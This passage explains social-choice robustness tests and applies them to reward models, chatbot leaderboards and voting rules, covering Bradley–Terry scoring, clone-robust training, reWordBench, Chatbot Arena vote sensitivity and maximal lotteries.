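A test of the method on 38 Formula 1 seasons treated each race as a voter who ranks the drivers. In the 2007 season, the champion had a 22 per cent chance of losing the title when an average of five random swaps were made across the whole championship. Of the 357 possible single swaps, 20 were enough to change who won the title.

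The champion's lead in points did not reliably predict how many swaps the result could withstand. The 2008 champion won by one point but remained the most likely winner even after many swaps. The 1988 champion won by three points, yet a rival became the more likely winner after relatively few. The 1994 champion took the title by one point, with eight wins, two second places and no points in the other six races. Of the 12 swaps that involved him, ten would have handed the title to the runner-up, because a driver who has won a race can only move down.

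A fragile result isn't necessarily wrong, and the original winner may still have the best claim. Boehmer and colleagues suggest that a group with a close result could recount or audit the ballots, continue the discussion, or collect more votes. The group should decide before the count how close a result must be to trigger one of these steps.

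## Checking rankings and reward models learned from human comparisons

Companies that train chatbots also aggregate preferences. They typically show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and repeat this with many people and prompts. They then use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every answer a score, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Public leaderboards use similar comparisons to rank chatbots.

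Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method treats disagreement between people as random error about a single right answer. If people really disagree, fitting one score to each answer settles their disagreement by some voting rule, even if nobody chose that rule.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option *x* a score *r*(*x*) and assumes that people prefer *x* to *y* with probability

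1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88 per cent. To fit the model, we choose the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

The model ranks options by Borda score if each option can have any score, people compare all pairs equally often, and we know what share of people prefer each option in every pair. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, whose main equation goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work.

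1. At the best fit, a slight change in one option's score cannot improve the fit. By calculus, this means that the option's predicted share of wins, added up over all its opponents, equals its actual share added up in the same way.
2. Give each option half a win against itself, in both the predicted and the actual totals. The predicted total for an option with score *t* is now the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *t*)) over all options *z*. This formula is the same for every option, and it rises as *t* rises.
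3. An option with a higher actual total must therefore have a higher score. Apart from the extra half, the actual total is the option's Borda score divided by the number of voters.

Many companies replace people's choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting scores. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which, like the Borda count, is not independent of clones.

### Three copies of one answer

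Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Fifty rank them B, A, C; 40 rank them A, C, B; and 10 rank them B, C, A. B therefore beats A in 60 per cent of comparisons, A beats C in 90 per cent, and B beats C in 60 per cent. We then add two copies of A, which are evenly matched with the original and each other.

| Answer | Total wins, one copy of each | Total wins, three copies of A |
|---|---|---|
| A (each copy) | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.3 |
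| B | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 3 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.4 |
| C | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 3 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

A has the highest score at first, but B overtakes it once there are three copies of A. Each extra copy gives B another opponent that it beats 60 per cent of the time, while A gets only another even match. Some people may prefer the second result because B is the majority winner, but the number of copies is no reason to prefer either result.

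Near-copies are common in this kind of data. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to produce a few main kinds of answer, each in many wordings. The company's sampling and filtering partly determine how many wordings of each answer the annotators see.

### How training enlarges a small gap

In this example, the fitted scores are close. A leads B by 0.15 with one copy of each, and B leads A by 0.09 with three copies of A. But training can turn a small lead into a large difference in behaviour.

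The standard method rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*β* × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose *β* is 20 and the chatbot originally gives A and B equally often, counting all wordings of A together. If we trained it on the scores from one copy of each, it would choose A in 95 per cent of the cases where it gives either A or B. If we used the scores from three copies, it would choose A in only 15 per cent. A designer should therefore test the trained chatbot as well as the reward model, since a seemingly negligible change in the scores may noticeably change the answers.

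### Clone-robust training

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would mean for training to ignore near-copies. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any list of answers and any tolerance *δ*, there is a distance *ε* small enough that adding an answer within *ε* of an existing one meets two conditions:

- The new answer and its neighbour get scores that differ by at most *δ*.
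- No existing answer's score changes by more than *δ*.

The definition assumes there are enough comparisons for the data to match people's real preferences. Procaccia and colleagues also assume that each person values similar answers almost equally.

They prove with an example that standard training fails this test. Three types of people compare answers a, b and c, and choose between any two in proportion to the weights below. For instance, someone of the first type picks a over b with probability 100/110.

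| Share of people | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Overall, a beats b 64 per cent of the time, b beats c 64 per cent, and c beats a 55 per cent. If we count each answer as winning half the time against itself, the win rates add up to 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. If we add an exact copy of c, b comes first with 2.14, ahead of a with 2.04. The order of the scores has changed, so at least one score must have changed. Because the copy is at distance zero from the original, no choice of *ε* can prevent this.

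Companies can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder. The proposed remedy represents all possible answers as points in a space and gives each answer in the data a *uniqueness weight*, which is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then multiplies the importance of each comparison by the weights of both answers. In the example with three copies of A, the copies share the weight of a single answer, so A stays first if the three distinct answers had equal weights before A was copied.

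For example, suppose the space is a unit square and the answers lie at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the first two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is robust to approximate clones.

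However, the two answers in the pair get unequal weights, 0.395 for the near-copy and 0.025 for the original. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that close neighbours can have very different weights and that the weights jump when two answers coincide. An exact copy at (1, 1) would leave each with about 0.19, but moving it to (0.999, 1) would cut the original's weight to less than 0.001. The guarantee for reward models still holds, because the pair's combined weight hardly changes and people value the two answers almost equally.

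### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the request "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and to simulate the annotators.

| Share of annotators | Favourite topic | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

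One dataset contained descriptions focused on food, art or romance. The other also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the results are averages over 20 training runs. Under standard training, romance had the highest average score without the restaurant descriptions, and art had the highest with them. Under weighted training, the average scores were roughly the same with and without the restaurant descriptions.

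The annotators' tastes explain the change. If they always followed their rankings, they would choose romance over art by 70 to 30, art over food by 70 to 30, and food over romance by 60 to 40. Adding restaurants therefore adds an option that usually loses to art and usually beats romance.

This experiment shows that near-copies can change which topic a reward model scores highest, but not how often this happens in practice. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct groups. Their theorem also requires many comparisons of each pair of answers, whereas in practice a newly written answer may appear in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers first, though the results may then depend on how the answers are grouped.

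### What counts as similar

Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee has a more basic limit, because it depends on the chosen measure of similarity. The designer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide when two answers count as close. This is again the problem of sorting inputs into classes, but it is easy to overlook because software usually measures the distances.

For example, "take this medicine with alcohol" and "don't take this medicine with alcohol" share almost all their words, but people will not value them almost equally. If the measure puts them close together, the guarantee no longer applies. Before relying on a measure, a designer could ask people to compare pairs that it treats as nearly identical and check for strong preferences.

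Near-copies can also cause trouble when the reward model can't give every answer its own score. In practice, a model calculates scores from features of the answers so that it can score answers nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which the Borda count never does.

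The proof uses pairs of near-identical answers. In one pair, everyone prefers the same answer, but the two answers differ so little that this preference hardly affects the fit. Comparisons between very different answers determine the weights, which happen to favour the answer in that pair that everyone likes less. A useful check is therefore to list the pairs on which all annotators agree and count how many the reward model gets wrong.

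A reward model can also miss a difference that ought to matter. Suppose everyone in one group picks b over a two thirds of the time. In another group, half the people pick b 99.9 per cent of the time and the other half pick it 33.4 per cent of the time. Both groups pick b two thirds of the time overall, but b's average lead on the Bradley–Terry scale is 0.7 in the first and 3.1 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues use groups like these to prove that no training method can always recover people's average scores from such data. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to recover them under certain conditions.

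### Rewording the answers

A simpler test is to reword the answers without changing their meaning and see whether the reward model still prefers the same one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The changes include paraphrasing, adding typing errors, and putting quotation marks around the text or spaces around the punctuation.

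Some of these changes could make an answer slightly worse, which would justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly checked whether the reward model still ranked the better answer first after they changed both answers.

Ten leading reward models all became less accurate when Wu and colleagues made changes to RewardBench that should not matter. In the benchmark's maths problems, the correct answer always gives its final result in a box, while the wrong one gives it under the heading "Answer". When these formats were swapped, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, apparently because it had learned to rely partly on the box. The changes also affected how the models ranked, with the most accurate of the seven conventional scoring models losing its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

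To reduce this problem, they trained a reward model on pairs of paraphrases and penalised it for scoring the two versions differently. If *s* is the human score for an answer *y*, and *y*′ is a paraphrase of it, the training minimises the average of

(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + *α*(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))².

A larger *α* gives more weight to treating paraphrases alike. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after all the types of change.

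| Type of prompt | Standard training: before, after | Paraphrase penalty: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6, 78.3 | 90.5, 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6, 54.1 | 66.4, 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6, 75.3 | 78.9, 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6, 65.9 | 84.9, 69.1 |

The penalty made accuracy fall less in every category, although it lowered accuracy on the original wording by about 2 to 6 points. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 5 to 12 points. The penalty reduced this loss for chat and safety, but hardly at all for difficult chat, and slightly increased it for reasoning. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose a chatbot's answers or train the chatbot, a language model judge preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59 per cent of cases.

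These figures probably understate how often rewording changes a preference. If accuracy falls by 5 points, at least 5 per cent of the preferences have flipped, but the true share may be higher because flips from wrong to right offset flips from right to wrong. A designer should count the flips directly. Checking some paraphrases by hand is also worthwhile, because a language model wrote them and may have changed the meaning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare its training method, Crome, with two others.

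### How many votes decide a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. It ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores, counting a tie as half a win for each. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the removal test to published data from this site and others, looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first.

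| Comparisons | Votes or matches removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| Professional men's tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
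| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena swaps the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote affects the scores in proportion to how far it is from the result the scores predict. When a model loses to an equal opponent, it falls half a win short of the prediction, but when it loses to an opponent it should beat 95 per cent of the time, it falls 0.95 of a win short.

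Checking every pair of votes would take too long, so Huang and colleagues first estimate each vote's influence. They then remove the most influential votes and refit the model exactly. The refit confirms any change they report, but they may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader. The test takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 comparisons.

The result means that the top two models' scores were almost equal, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. It does not mean that the two votes were mistaken or that losing two random votes would probably change the leader. Basketball rankings are nearly as sensitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is less sensitive because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may make a near-tie at the top less likely.

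One remedy is to report close models as tied. The leaderboard publishes a version of its ranking that accounts for statistical uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues found cases where removing a few votes still made a model lose its sole first place. A leaderboard could also publish how many votes each model's lead depends on, as an election report can give the margin of victory.

### Ratings that ignore duplicates

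Duplicates can also distort leaderboards. Suppose three AI models behave like rock, paper and scissors: each always beats one of the others and loses to the third. If developers enter several copies of paper, scissors will have the highest average win rate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that entering many slightly weaker near-copies of a model can raise its rank under a similar measure. On sites that let anyone submit prompts, people can also submit many versions of a prompt on which their favourite model does well.

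*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rating that does not change when exact copies of models or tasks are added. It is based on an imaginary three-player game in which two players each pick a model and the third picks a task. Each of the first two players earns their model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The third earns the size of the difference, and so favours tasks that separate the models.

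We look for a joint plan, possibly with random choices, from which no player expects to gain by switching. If several plans qualify, we choose one that minimizes the expected gain from the best switch, then from the next best, and so on. A model's rating is the average gain or loss from switching to it, so no rating is above zero.

Copying a model adds another possible switch, but switching to the copy brings the same gain as switching to the original. The plan can also split the original's probability among the copies without changing anyone's gain. The ratings therefore stay the same, and the same reasoning applies to copied tasks. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the three models tie however many copies of paper there are.

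Marris and colleagues applied the rating to August 2024 data from LiveBench, which tests models on 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with different strengths. The tie is reasonable if nobody has said which tasks matter most, but it is less helpful to someone who has to buy one model.

Ignoring duplicate tasks can also discard useful information. If half of all users ask for help with code, similar coding prompts may deserve half the weight, but a clone-invariant rating gives them no extra weight however many people submit them. A designer who wants the rating to reflect actual use should measure that use separately and set the weights openly, instead of relying on whichever prompts arrive.

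Near-duplicate tasks are harder to handle than exact copies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that two natural requirements conflict: near-duplicates should share the weight of one task, and their weights should be almost equal. Suppose a benchmark has two near-duplicates, X and Y, and one task unlike them. The weights are then about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Now add a task that is far closer to Y than X is. If Y and the new task share Y's weight, they get 1/8 each and X keeps 1/4. X then has twice the weight of Y, even though X and Y are near-duplicates.

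Berriaud and Wattenhofer still require near-duplicates to have almost equal weights. They require only that adding a near-duplicate leaves the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged, and they construct weights that meet both conditions. Their method also depends on the designer's measure of similarity.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses a similar game to train a chatbot without giving each answer a score. It looks for the chatbot whose answers people prefer most often over those of its toughest possible rival. In practice, developers approach this goal by training the chatbot against versions of itself.

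In the three-answer example, this method chooses B whether there is one copy of A or three, because B beats every other answer. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method mixes several answers. With the Paris annotators' rankings, it would focus on romance 40 per cent of the time, food 40 per cent and art 20 per cent. If an exact copy of the food description were added, the two copies would share food's 40 per cent, and the shares for romance and art would stay the same.

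For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, this result is a maximal lottery, which the next section describes. Halpern and colleagues report that a maximal lottery has nearly the smallest worst-case loss of total utility possible for a method that uses anonymous comparisons. Their finding assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that their choices closely follow their utilities.

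But near-copies can still affect the mixture, no matter how similar they are to the original. This may do little harm if probability only moves between wordings that people value almost equally. To check, a designer can add paraphrases of one answer, retrain, and compare how often the chatbot gives each kind of answer before and after.

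## Choosing a procedure that passes the tests that matter

No procedure can pass every test described so far, because some of the tests conflict. A designer therefore has to decide which ones matter for a particular decision, and can do so in five steps:

1. List the differences that must not change the result, and say why each gives no reason for a change.
2. Put the inputs into a standard form. Merge duplicates, fix a common scale for any utilities, and fix the level of detail.
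3. Choose a rule, including its tie-break.
4. Make the listed changes to real ballots, or to realistic ones if nobody has voted yet, and see whether the result changes.
5. Decide what the group will do if a test fails.

The group should settle all of this before anyone knows the votes, and then repeat step 4 on the final ballots.

The list in step 1 should also include changes that ought to matter, along with the option each should help. One example, from *Split Cycle*, is that adding voters who rank an option last should never make it win. Instant-runoff voting can fail this test. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C; three rank B, C, A; and four rank C, A, B. A drops out and B beats C by 5 to 4. If two more voters arrive and rank A, B, C, then B drops out instead, and C, the newcomers' last choice, beats A by 7 to 4.

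Step 2 can take a lot of work with large datasets. Procaccia and colleagues point out that if a method is sensitive to near-duplicates, someone has to check for them whenever the dataset grows. Their uniqueness weights make this check unnecessary but require a measure of similarity.

The random changes in step 4 show how often a result flips, but they can miss rare failures. If none of 300 random trials changes the result, the true rate of flips could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The designer should therefore also search for the smallest change that alters the winner.

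### An audit of 100 ballots

Suppose 40 voters rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; and 25 rank C, B, A. The designer wants the result to stay the same if a losing option is withdrawn, copies of A are added, or a few votes are recorded incorrectly. The table shows which option wins under each rule.

| Change to the ballots | Plurality | Borda count | Instant-runoff | Head-to-head majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
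| None | A | B | B | B |
| C withdraws | B | B | B | B |
| One clone of A joins, just below A on every ballot | A | B | B | B |
| Two clones of A join, just below A on every ballot | A | A | B | B |
| Six ballots change from B, C, A to C, B, A | A | B | C | B |

**Plurality** elects A with 40 votes, but B beats A by 60 to 40 once C withdraws.

**The Borda count** elects B with 135 points, ahead of C with 85 and A with 80. Each clone gives A an extra point on all 100 ballots and B an extra point on only 60, so A gains 40 points on B. B still leads by 195 to 180 after one clone, but A leads by 280 to 255 after two, so testing with only one clone would not reveal the failure.

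**Instant-runoff voting** elects B because C drops out first. After the six ballots change, C has 31 first choices and B has 29, so B drops out and C beats A by 60 to 40. Yet 69 voters still prefer B to C. Five changed ballots would have been enough to tie B with C in first choices, although B's lead of 20 in the last round makes the result look safe against nine.

**Head-to-head majority** elects B throughout. B initially beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25, and none of the changes reverses either result. The procedure works here only because one option beats each of the others.

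Merging B and C would have prevented all these failures, because every voter ranks them next to each other. In the two-stage count that Berker and colleagues describe, B and C together beat A by 60 to 40, and B then beats C. All four rules therefore elect B in every row of the table.

However, one unusual ballot can remove this protection. If one voter changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, plurality elects A again, so the designer still needs a rule that handles near-clones.

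In the audit, the designer must also consider the flip loss. As in the brick example, if B and C are two drafts of the same plan, a switch from B to C may hardly matter, even though more voters oppose it (75) than oppose a switch to A (60). The designer could ask a sample of voters how much they would mind each switch.

Delemazure measured how often such failures occur with real ballots from 1,070 Scottish elections, treating each election as if it had one winner and removing each losing candidate in turn. The winner stayed the same after every removal in 98 per cent of elections under ranked pairs, 93 per cent under instant-runoff voting, 84 per cent under the Borda count and 68 per cent under plurality.

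### Maximal lotteries

Suppose the 25 voters who rank C first had ranked A second instead of B. A would then beat B by 65 to 35, B would beat C by 75 to 25, and C would beat A by 60 to 40. Each option loses to another, so the group needs another way to choose. Ranked pairs and Split Cycle both discard C's victory over A, the narrowest of the three, and elect A. But A would lose to C if B withdrew.

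A *maximal lottery* instead gives each option a chance of winning. The *margin* of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. If *p*(x) is the chance of choosing x, the lottery is maximal when, for every option y,

Σₓ *p*(x) × margin(x, y) ≥ 0.

In other words, if we draw an option from the lottery and hold a vote between it and y, its average margin is never negative. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) explains that such a lottery always exists and is unique if the number of voters is odd.

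In the cycle above, A beats B by a margin of 30, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three chances, the lottery must satisfy these conditions:

- Against A: 20*c* − 30*b* ≥ 0, so *c* is at least 1.5*b*.
- Against B: 30*a* − 50*c* ≥ 0, so *a* is at least 5/3 of *c*, and therefore at least 2.5*b*.
- Against C: 50*b* − 20*a* ≥ 0, so *a* is at most 2.5*b*.

Therefore *a* = 2.5*b* and *c* = 1.5*b*. The chances must add up to 1, so A gets 50 per cent, B gets 20 and C gets 30. Each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

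If there is a majority winner, it wins for certain, so B wins on the original 100 ballots. By contrast, *random dictatorship*, which picks one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, would give A a 40 per cent chance even though 60 voters rank A last.

The number of options partly determines how often a maximal lottery leaves the result to chance. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulations with 15 voters in which a majority winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options, but only 59 per cent of the time with 50.

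Exact clones don't affect the other options' chances. If B2 joins the cycle as a clone of B, the two have the same margins against A and C, so only their combined chance matters in those contests. A keeps 50 per cent, C keeps 30, and B and B2 share 20. If a majority prefers B2 to B, B2 gets the whole 20 per cent. Removing an option with no chance of winning also leaves the others' chances unchanged, because the conditions for the remaining options still hold. But removing an option that has a chance can change the others' chances. If B is removed, for example, C's chance rises from 30 per cent to 100.

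Maximal lotteries also respect agreement between separate groups of voters. If two groups choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Instant-runoff voting can fail this test. Suppose a second group of 73 voters joins the original 100. In the second group, 18 voters rank A, B, C; 20 rank B, C, A; and 35 rank C, B, A. Each group elects B on its own, but together they elect C. An organiser who can divide or merge electorates could exploit this. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under some basic conditions, no rule without randomness can both respect such agreement and be independent of clones.

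### Near-clones and changing electorates

Halpern and colleagues warn that an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 51 voters prefer A to B and 50 prefer B to A, so A wins for certain. Then B2 joins. One of A's supporters ranks B2 first, A second and B third, and everyone else ranks B2 directly above B. B2 now beats A by 51 to 50 and B by 101 to 0, so it wins for certain. Only one voter in 101 ranks A between B2 and B, and adding equal numbers of voters to both sides makes that share as small as we like.

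The change is so large because A and B were almost tied. In the 100-voter cycle, a near-clone shifts the chances much less. Suppose everyone prefers B2 to B, but only two of the 40 voters who rank A first would put B2 above A. The chances then become 52 per cent for A, 21 for B2 and 27 for C. A designer should therefore measure the shift on real ballots.

A small change in who votes can have a similar effect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three AI models and two groups of users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Each preference has 80 per cent support within its group. If 51 per cent of users speak English, model 1 wins for certain. At 49 per cent, models 1 and 3 each have about a 49.5 per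 cent chance of winning, and model 2 has about a 1 per cent chance.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst average result across all the mixes of users that the designer considers plausible. If any mix is possible here, the lottery picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. It wins at least 40 per cent of comparisons with any model in either group, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20 per cent against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The robust lottery is also unaffected by added copies that are no better than the original against any opponent. Its drawback is that it may randomise even when the current users have a clear favourite.

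### Rules against tests

In the table, a rule is immune to spoilers if a newcomer that doesn't win can't unseat a winner that beats it head to head. The next column shows whether adding voters who rank the winner first can make it lose.

| Rule | Elects any majority winner | Independent of exact clones | Immune to spoilers | New supporters never hurt the winner | One winner, apart from rare ties |
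|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland's rule | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes, with a suitable tie-break | No | No | Yes |
| Schulze's rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
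| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | If the winner was certain | If the winner was certain | By a random draw |

A "no" means that the rule fails on some ballots, though perhaps rarely. Ranked pairs can have spoilers, but it had very few in the Scottish elections. A group that expects duplicates and must choose one winner could reasonably use it. Split Cycle suits a group that worries more about spoilers and can accept an occasional tie.

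A procedure with a "yes" for one test can also fail a related one. Under instant-runoff voting, new supporters can't make the winner lose, but existing voters can do so by ranking it higher. C won after the six ballots were changed in the audit. If 12 of the voters who rank A, B, C then move C to the top, A drops out first and B beats C by 57 to 43.

No rule can satisfy all the safeguards, because some of them conflict:

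- Arrow's independence condition conflicts with consistent group rankings, respect for unanimity and the absence of a dictator.
- The deletion test conflicts with following majorities and always naming one winner.
- Keeping every winner that beats a newcomer conflicts with naming one winner whenever all majorities differ in size.
- Independence of clones conflicts with respecting agreement between separate electorates, unless the rule uses chance.
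- Independence of near-clones conflicts with majority rule between two options.
- Translation invariance conflicts with treating voters equally if the group must answer every question and there are enough questions.
- Stability under extra detail conflicts with overruling spurious unanimity.
- Continuity conflicts with anonymity and unanimity when people can prefer any direction on a circle.

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) proves that the third conflict arises once there are four options, assuming that the rule treats all voters equally and all options equally.

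### What to do when tests disagree

Sometimes two equally defensible versions of the input give different winners, or majority preferences form a cycle. The group can then keep a set of winners, hold a lottery, fall back on a default or deliberate further, but each option creates an incentive for a different kind of manipulation.

Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, BAC and CBA. B beats both A and C by majority vote. If the first voter falsely reports ACB, the majority preferences form a cycle. The table shows the result.

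| Fallback | Result of the false ballot | Main cost | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of winners | A, B and C all remain | The group still has to choose | Whoever makes the final choice |
| Lottery | Each option has a one-third chance | People may not accept a decision by chance | Voters willing to gamble on their favourite |
| Default, here A | A wins | One option has an advantage before the vote | Supporters of the default |
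| More deliberation | The group postpones its decision | Time, with no guarantee of agreement | People who benefit from delay or control the discussion |

A set of winners shows which options the ballots did not rule out. *Split Cycle* suggests choosing among them at random or holding a runoff, perhaps with additional voters. But Holliday and colleagues prove that if a rule never removes a winner because of a newcomer that the winner beats, adding such a newcomer must sometimes lengthen the list of winners. Their proof again assumes equal treatment, and a single winner between any two options that aren't tied. So someone who expects to make the final choice may have a reason to nominate more options.

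A lottery is easiest to accept when the group decides often or can divide what it is choosing. Brandl and colleagues suggest using one for a team's daily choice of restaurant, or treating the probabilities as shares of a budget. They expect a lottery for the American presidency to be highly controversial.

They also report that voters can't manipulate a maximal lottery when a majority winner exists. This is true if voters care only about whether an outcome better than that winner is more likely than a worse one. In the three-voter example, the false ballot makes both chances one third, so it gains the first voter nothing by this standard. But if that voter values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, the false ballot raises their expected utility from 1 to about 3.7. Random dictatorship removes this incentive, but it often leaves the result to chance even when majority preferences are clear.

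A default is quick and may be justified by a prior commitment, such as the presumption of innocence. But the first voter gains more from it than from any other fallback, because it guarantees A. The group should be wary of a default that some members strongly want, since those members gain whenever a test fails.

Deliberation might remove the cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory that discussion can lead people to see the options along a single line, such as from cheap to expensive, so that Black's result about the median voter applies. Surveys of preferences before and after group discussions are consistent with this theory, but it needs more evidence. Deliberation may fail, so the group should set a deadline for it and choose in advance another fallback to use after that.
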